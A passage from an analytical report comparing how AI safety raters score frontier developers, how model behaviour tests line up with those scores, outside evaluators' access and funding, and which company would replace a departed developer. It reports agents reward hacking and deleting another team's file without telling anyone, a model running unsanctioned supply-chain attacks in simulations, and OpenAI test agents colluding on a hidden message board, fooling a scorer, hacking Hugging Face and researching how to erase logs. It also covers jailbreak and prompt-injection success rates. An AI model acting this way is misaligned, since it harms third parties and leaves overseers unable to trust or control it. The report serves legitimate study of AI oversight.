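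All that brings its score to 51%, nearly three times the median and about one and a half times Anthropic's score. Stelling and colleagues see this as evidence that companies could promise much more than they do, since at least one rival has already made each of the promises.

The gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 percentage points for governance, 33 for risk treatment, 31 for risk identification and 11 for risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers suggest that these differences reflect two separate problems. Companies in other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI developer could copy them now. But nobody has a good method for deciding how much catastrophic risk from AI is tolerable, or for showing that safeguards keep the risk below that level. Even a company that copied all its rivals would score only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation,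 and a higher score would take new research.

The 51% figure may overstate what a leading developer could easily do. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five. Such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write, because their models are less likely to reach the dangerous thresholds. Practices also may not transfer between companies. Amazon's security plan, for example, relies on its own cloud encryption systems. Finally, taking the highest of twelve scores favors any that graders set slightly too high.

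The ceiling is a poor estimate of what would follow if a developer vanished. No single rival combines all the best practices, and a group of rivals would bring their average practices as well as their best ones. Anthropic's 34% is 16 points above the median and 17 points below the ceiling, so whether it looks careful or careless depends on which of the two it is compared with.

### How much a promise is worth

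Stelling and colleagues note that a company's written commitments can mislead because it may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share its models' test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. The criteria also check only whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

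A developer's score can fall because the wording of its framework changed, even if its conduct did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) printed SaferAI's scores from July 2025, when Google DeepMind had 28% for having people who advise and challenge management. By the time of the later assessment, the company had issued a new framework and its score had halved to 14%. The old framework named three internal councils, while the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well have kept meeting, but outsiders no longer had anything specific to hold the company to.

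xAI's score for handling incidents fell from 75% to 50% over the same period. In February 2025 it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Here the loss is easier to interpret, because the company explicitly gave itself permission to do less.

Anthropic's score is out of date too. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of its policy, and the version released in February 2026 no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. SaferAI's criterion on pausing is worth about 3% of the total, and Anthropic had half marks on it. Losing those marks would lower its score by 1.6 points, enough to put it just behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. That is a small drop for a change that many people would consider the most important in the document. eWEEK's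 *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed similar pledges, so other scores in the table may be too high.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines makes written commitments better evidence of how companies behave than they used to be. It could also encourage companies to write vaguer commitments, which would lower their SaferAI scores even if their practices stayed the same.

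### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch was an attempt to score conduct. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what companies were doing about the risk of a catastrophe from future AI systems, and collected the public evidence on a website. He rebuilt it in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. An archived copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) gives the weights and scores as of 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
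|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
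| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while working to escape control. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able to catch scheming models, and to safely use a model that might be scheming. He defined extreme security as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. He weighted each category by how important he thought it was for safety and how much the evidence could reveal about it.

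He put far more emphasis on loss of control than SaferAI did. Preventing scheming alone accounted for 21% of his total, compared with 3.75% for SaferAI's criteria on measures against loss of control.

Most companies scored close to zero because of what Stein-Perlman asked for in each category, not because of how he weighted the categories. He was judging whether companies were preparing for much more dangerous models than they had, and most were doing nothing he could see. No company scored above 12% for misuse, 8% for scheming or 5% for security, and these three categories made up 45% of the total. Equal weights for all seven categories would have given almost the same result, with Anthropic at 26%, Google DeepMind at 20%, OpenAI at 15%, Meta and xAI at 4% each, Microsoft at 3% and DeepSeek at 1%.

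In Stein-Perlman's ratings, an imaginary company with the best score in every category would have reached only 29%, two points more than Anthropic. On this evidence, a developer would have gained little by copying its rivals, because they hadn't solved the hard problems either. A similar calculation with SaferAI's scores, averaging the best score in each of its four dimensions, gives about 38%, four points more than Anthropic.

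Small amounts of credit also determine the order of the lowest-scoring companies. Nearly all of Meta's 5% comes from publishing and supporting safety research, and most of xAI's 3% comes from sharing information about risks, so neither score indicates much about how the company handles a dangerous model. Before the site closed, Stein-Perlman raised Meta's and xAI's risk assessment scores from 1% to 6% and OpenAI's score for preventing misuse from 5% to 9%, but did not change the overall picture.

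In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it had so many numbers, he answered that they conveyed real information and were better than any available substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair, because halving the distance to 100% doesn't necessarily halve any risk. The scores do show which companies had done something and which had done almost nothing, a distinction that depends much less on the exact scale.

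### Narrower comparisons

Several other assessments are narrower. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a set of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWEEK, they found varying levels of alignment with the practices and called for better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and managing models after release. The assessment covers how companies manage risk, so it comes closer to measuring conduct than a transparency ranking does. But outsiders can usually judge such practices only from what companies document, and the reported finding is too general to calculate a practice gap from.

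Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, measures whether companies disclose information about matters such as their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. IBM does not compete at the frontier, and its high score for openness does not reflect how difficult its safety problems are. A company could score well by publishing detailed evidence that its model is dangerous. Disclosure still matters for comparing developers because every other rater depends on it.

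In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, found published safety results for 31 of 857 model releases by Chinese developers, or about 3.6%. Developers may have tested some of the others privately, perhaps in some cases to satisfy Chinese regulators. Only a few of the 857 could compete at the frontier, so the share among the strongest Chinese models could be quite different. A published result could come from a test for offensive language or from one for help with biological weapons. Chinese developers are hard to score on safety practice because most of their releases have no published safety result to grade.

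## Do the ratings measure how safe a developer is?

A practice gap is only as reliable as the scores behind it. One check is whether other raters agree with the scores. A harder check is whether high-scoring companies behave better than low-scoring ones.

### Agreement between raters

In July 2025, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch all had current scores for the same five companies. SaferAI's percentages below come from a TIME article preserved on Longterm Wiki and differ by up to two points from those in its researchers' later paper.

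| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6S ÷ (n³ − n), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agreed on the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI, but differed by two places on Meta and by one place each on Google DeepMind and xAI. S is therefore 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7. The correlation is also 0.7 between SaferAI and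 AI Lab Watch, and it is 0.8 between the institute and AI Lab Watch.

These figures are limited evidence of agreement because there are only 120 ways to order five companies. Two raters who ordered them at random would reach 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time, and 0.8 or higher about 7% of the time. Still, all three raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI above Meta and xAI. They disagreed on Google DeepMind, which came second, third or fourth.

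The raters agreed much less about the size of the gaps. SaferAI and the institute give Anthropic about twice xAI's score, while AI Lab Watch gives it nine times as much. All three think Meta would be a less careful replacement for Anthropic, but Meta's score is 63% of Anthropic's according to SaferAI, 40% according to the institute and 19% according to AI Lab Watch.

Even the raters' agreement on how developers rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters share sources. All three read the same safety frameworks and technical reports, so a misleading document could mislead all of them. The Future of Life Institute also borrows from the other two. It adopted SaferAI's indicators and received the evidence behind them for the 2026 edition, although its own reviewers did the scoring. For its Existential Safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research and adds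 newer papers and companies that the list left out.

### How the models behave

Testing the models themselves reduces this dependence on company documents. In an early attempt in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that testers could jailbreak Anthropic's Claude models, or talk them out of their safeguards, more often than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, though they made fewer mistakes as a result.

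All three raters had just placed Anthropic above OpenAI, but neither company clearly did better in these tests. The models tested are now long out of date, and each company chose the tests it ran on the other's models, so the exercise is mainly of historical interest.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a more current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has results from 17 benchmarks and covers 78 model releases. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data.

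One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that fools the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone.

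The table shows some of the results beside each developer's score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating | Developer's index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2.01 |
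| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 2.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 2.01 |

If each developer is judged by its best model, the order is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI. The index puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but otherwise has the same order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four companies, a correlation this high would happen by chance about one time in six. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is also uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the lower end is close to the figure for GPT-6.2 Sol.

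Differences within companies are a bigger problem for company-wide ratings. Google DeepMind's models cheat at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between its best model and xAI's Grok. Google DeepMind would come last if it were judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. A customer who switched from Claude to Gemini could therefore get an agent that cheats twice or fifteen times as often, depending on the model.

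The order also depends on the test. Indirect prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting them. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A single attempt therefore succeeds about half as often against Astra, but a determined attacker would try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 77% chance of getting through at least once with Astra and a 96% chance with Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative,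 but they show how a large difference in a test score can shrink when attackers try repeatedly.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on ordinary tasks is relevant to catastrophic risk. There is some evidence for this. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 showing that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

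However, a good honesty score on one kind of task does not guarantee good behavior on another. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether it would launch unauthorized attacks during a cybersecurity exercise. Another AI model simulated the whole exercise, so the attacks could do no real damage, and the testers switched off the filters that would normally block them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model launched such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) describes the model creating fake identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

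About two months later, a newer model in the same family had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, the two tests may measure different things, or training may have taught the model to pass tests. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training just teaches models to game alignment benchmarks.

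### The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 offer a rare chance to compare a company's grades with what it did soon afterwards.

In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, where they were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched how to fake or delete records of their actions.

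*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, notes that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible. *Agent“越狱”的120小时，与一份“粗制滥造”的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI took more than a week to notice the intrusion.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 index on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack. Its panel ranked OpenAI second overall and gave it the highest Risk Assessment score of the nine companies. But the panel gave OpenAI only a D+ for Existential Safety, which covers how a company monitors its internal models. It also advised the company to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before using it widely, not after. So the reviewers had identified roughly the right weakness, though the overall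 ranking did not show it.

They could not have known how serious the weakness was. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agents had already built an unauthorized message board in May, after the company accidentally gave them impossible tasks. That was before the institute's cut-off date, but there was no public record of it.

The break-in also shows that safety testing carries risks of its own. OpenAI's agents went out of control during the kind of dangerous-capability test that raters reward companies for running. A company that ran no such tests would get a worse grade for Risk Assessment, but it could not have had this accident. Testing is still worth doing, because a company that doesn't test may release a dangerous model without knowing it. Raters would need to look at how securely a company runs its tests as well as how many it runs.

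The episode also doesn't clearly separate OpenAI from its closest rival. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies, and UK AISI links to a Reuters report of a similar case at Meta. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models taking unauthorized actions online during a UK evaluation by outside testers. All three developers are in the top four of the index. Lower-ranked companies may have had no incidents, or they may have run fewer tests or failed to notice what their agents were doing.

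The other episode counts in OpenAI's favor. In September 2026 the company shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Huxiu attributes the decision to a safety review.

The raters had given little reason to expect this decision. The institute's reviewers had criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group and for weakening its promise to pause. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that those criticisms were either too harsh or irrelevant. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's written rules required the decision or its executives simply chose it. The company was also under unusual pressure because members of Congress were demanding action over the break-in, as *AISN #79* reported in August (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A longer or more expensive delay would have been a better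 test of the company's commitment.

Both episodes involved models that the public could not use. Trackers like Gray Swan's mostly compare released models, so they give limited information about cases like these. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons deserves some credit, but the model may still be dangerous while the company's staff are working with it.

### Four causes of error

Raters make some mistakes that more data alone won't fix.

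Ratings based on promises can overstate how safe a developer is. SaferAI's scores are open to this error because they cover only written frameworks. The institute's 2026 panel found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Ratings based on promises can also understate a developer's safety, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

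Stelling and colleagues defend the practice of rating companies' written commitments. When one company makes a promise, its rivals have a harder time claiming that such a promise is impractical. Companies also often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and European and Californian rules now refer to the frameworks. These are good reasons to publish the ratings, but they don't show that a company with a higher score is safer. The institute has tried to measure conduct more directly. Its president, Max Tegmark, told TIME in 2025 that he wanted people to see which companies were "walking the walk", and the 2026 edition added an indicator for serious incidents.

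The Future of Life Institute's index counts disclosure as part of safety. In July 2025 it ranked xAI above Meta, while the other two raters ranked Meta higher. One reason was that it gave xAI a C+ for Information Sharing and Meta a D. Without that domain, xAI's average would fall to between 0.94 and 1.02, and Meta's would be between 1.01 and 1.07. Meta would almost certainly move ahead, and the index's rank correlation with each of the other raters would rise to 0.9.

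Openness can also hurt a company's rating. OpenAI published its own account of the break-in and let METR publish another, so reviewers will have detailed evidence against it that a more secretive company would never supply. Huxiu judged METR's account fuller than OpenAI's 38-page report, which it said played down key facts. The institute tried to limit the problem by choosing indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. That is sensible, but the score still partly measures how much a company publishes.

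**The criteria change between editions.** The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. Many have stayed the same, but the Current Harms domain has changed a lot. It had eight indicators in July 2025 and now has nine, only six of which are the same. The institute dropped two that tested how well models withstand attacks, one of them based on a Gray Swan contest, and added three that cover benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, serious incidents and military use. OpenAI's grade in this domain fell from a B to a C over the same period, which may partly reflect worse conduct and partly the new criteria. The institute also moved companies' stance on safety laws from the governance domain to Information Sharing, so the same lobbying now affects a different grade.

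For this reason, comparing several companies within one edition is more reliable than comparing one company's scores across editions. Comparing a developer with its likely replacements requires only one edition.

**Letter grades treated as quantities.** The institute averages letter grades as numbers, which assumes that the steps between them are equally important. Nobody has shown that they are. In July 2025, xAI had an F for both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, while Meta had an F only for Existential Safety. If an F were scored as −2 instead of 0, to treat it as much worse than a D, Meta would move ahead of xAI, based on the published letters.

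Ratios are even less meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. If an F were worth 1 and an A were worth 5, Anthropic's 2.64 would become 3.64 and xAI's 1.23 would become 2.23, so Anthropic's score would be about 1.6 times xAI's instead of 2.1 times. SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's percentages have a natural zero, but a score of 20% doesn't mean a developer is half as safe as one with 40%, so they also give only a rough ordering.

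A cautious way to use the ratings is to calculate the practice gap between two developers separately on each rater's scale and check whether it favors the same developer every time. In July 2025, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI favored Anthropic on all three scales. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind favored OpenAI on two scales and Google DeepMind on the third, so it would be unwise to base much on that gap.

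### What outside evaluators can check, and who pays them

Evaluators with access to a company's unreleased models can find things that raters can't. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the model with all, some or none of their safeguards. One early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with all their safeguards had always refused, so the flaw was in a backup layer. An outside rater reading OpenAI's documents could not have found it.

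However, the company decides how much evaluators can see. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but after they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them broader data. METR says this greatly improved the report.

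Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement in October. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The public therefore has to rely on the evaluators' conclusions about the information Anthropic withholds. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the approach will create meaningful oversight.

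Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but nobody can yet certify that those tests would catch a model that was hiding its intentions. This limits the evidence on every developer, including those with the best grades.

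Money creates further doubts, which Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports alongside the doubts about the science. Evaluators have different arrangements:

- METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says it took nothing from the companies themselves and had not carried out any paid evaluations.
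- Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. OpenAI also appointed one of its co-founders, Zico Kolter, to its board in 2024.
- UK AISI is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, although it still needs their cooperation to test a model before release.

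None of this shows that an evaluator has slanted its findings, but OpenAI's lead on the reward-hacking test would be more convincing if a group without Gray Swan's ties reproduced it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set common rules on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have serious loopholes. The employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in the companies it assesses. He also argues that the rules can't address the influence companies have because they control future access, since an evaluator who writes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back.

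The worry is reasonable, although METR's experience is some evidence against it. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was very unflattering to OpenAI, and less than two months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it had announced for any evaluator. But Anthropic might not mind seeing a competitor criticized. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic continues the arrangement after METR publishes something equally damaging about Anthropic.

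## Who would fill a developer's place?

Calculating a practice gap requires scoring every developer and deciding whose scores to use for the replacement. That choice is hard because a frontier developer fills several roles at once. It may sell the most capable model, and it has customers and sometimes government contracts. It also employs scarce researchers, controls a stock of chips, and has a voice when lawmakers write AI rules. If it disappeared, a different successor could take over each role, and one or two roles might go unfilled.

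### The most capable model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's newest model ranks first with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second when it was released on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it gained five points over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57, so its score is about 62. Google DeepMind released the third-ranked model a day later, with a score of 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

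| Developer that vanishes | Its best model | Best model left | Change in the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | −3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon (61) | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 0 |

Only Anthropic's exit would lower the top score, and not by much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, when it launched the current version of the index, that the highest score on 27 October was 58, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Google both passed that score within about three weeks. Losing Anthropic in late November would therefore have set the best public model back by only weeks.

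The order behind the leader changes just as fast. In the October ranking, Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind Anthropic's and seven behind OpenAI's. If Anthropic had disappeared then, OpenAI would have been the obvious replacement. By 18 November Google was one point behind OpenAI, and the two looked about equally able to replace Anthropic. A replacement mix based on a ranking can therefore be out of date within a month.

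The ranking also depends on the kind of work. In a separate Artificial Analysis index of coding agents, Gemini 4 Neon scores 59, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 58, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores no higher than GPT-6 Astra. Neon costs $6.86 per coding task, against $15.47 for Fable 5.2. A software company that lost access to Claude could move to Google without losing performance on this benchmark, and would save money.

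### Open-weight models

Some possible successors are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag using a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for tracking progress over time. An open model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

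The lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also warns that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Other estimates put open models further behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Similarly, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Three months is therefore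 probably near the low end of the range.

An open model three months behind the frontier could still take over a lot of work immediately. Its users would get roughly what customers of the best models were paying for in late summer. The bigger difference is in safety practice, because a developer cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

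### Customers, researchers and influence

Not all customers need the best model. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, about four times as much as Gemini 4 Neon, so the people who pay for it presumably have hard problems. Most of them would probably go to OpenAI or Google. Customers with simpler work have more choice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work. If so, open-weight developers would take over a larger share of routine business tasks than of research or difficult coding. There is little public data on how customers would split.

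A developer's researchers would choose their next employers. Staff from a careful company might make their new employers more careful, but Google's history is mixed evidence for this. In 2018 an employee revolt made Google give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. When close to 600 employees signed a letter against a classified military deal this spring, Google's leaders went ahead anyway, according to Fortune (2026). The developer's chips would go to whoever could pay for them, whether or not the buyer was careful.

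A developer's influence on policy is the part of its role most likely to go unfilled. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has argued for strong controls on chip exports and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company that took over Anthropic's customers would have no reason to adopt these positions. OpenAI, for example, opposed California's Senate Bill 53. A company that lobbies against sensible rules might have no successor in that role either.

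### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In 2026 Anthropic lost its place as a supplier to the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Until then Claude, supplied through the data company Palantir, was the only model on the military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems, and that their makers had lifted the models' usual safeguards there.

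The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow two uses:

- Mass domestic surveillance. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
- Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not rule these out forever, but considered current models too unreliable, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

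The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and force the company to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act. It said that no vendor should "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). Amodei refused but offered a smooth transition to another supplier. The Pentagon made the designation official in early March, and President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

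Other developers quickly reached agreements with the War Department. xAI had already agreed on 23 February to "all lawful uses" on classified systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day after Amodei published his refusal, and Google followed in late April. By early May the department had announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, which DW describes as an open-source AI startup.

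The terms differed, so the table sets them beside the ones Anthropic had wanted.

| Company | Permitted uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the Pentagon refused) | Everything except two uses | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even where the law allows them |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human. Cloud access only, with OpenAI running its own safeguards |
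| Google (from press reports) | Any lawful government purpose | Qualified language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google must help adjust its safety settings if the government asks |

OpenAI's place in this table is the most disputed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its contract has more guardrails than Anthropic's original one. It says the company keeps control of its safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It also argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would have to run the model on the device. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the claim that the deal prevents mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best".

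Critics have some grounds for doubt because OpenAI's limit on weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", while Anthropic's would have applied regardless of what the law required. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government cannot loosen the limit by changing them later. Anthropic was stricter about which uses to forbid, though OpenAI may be stricter about enforcing its limits. OpenAI added explicit language on surveillance on 2 March, after a public backlash.

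Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's reported terms as more permissive than OpenAI's. However, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the "any lawful government purpose" wording comes from one anonymous source and that Google has not confirmed it. Google does not accept all military work, though. According to Tom's Hardware, it dropped out of a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

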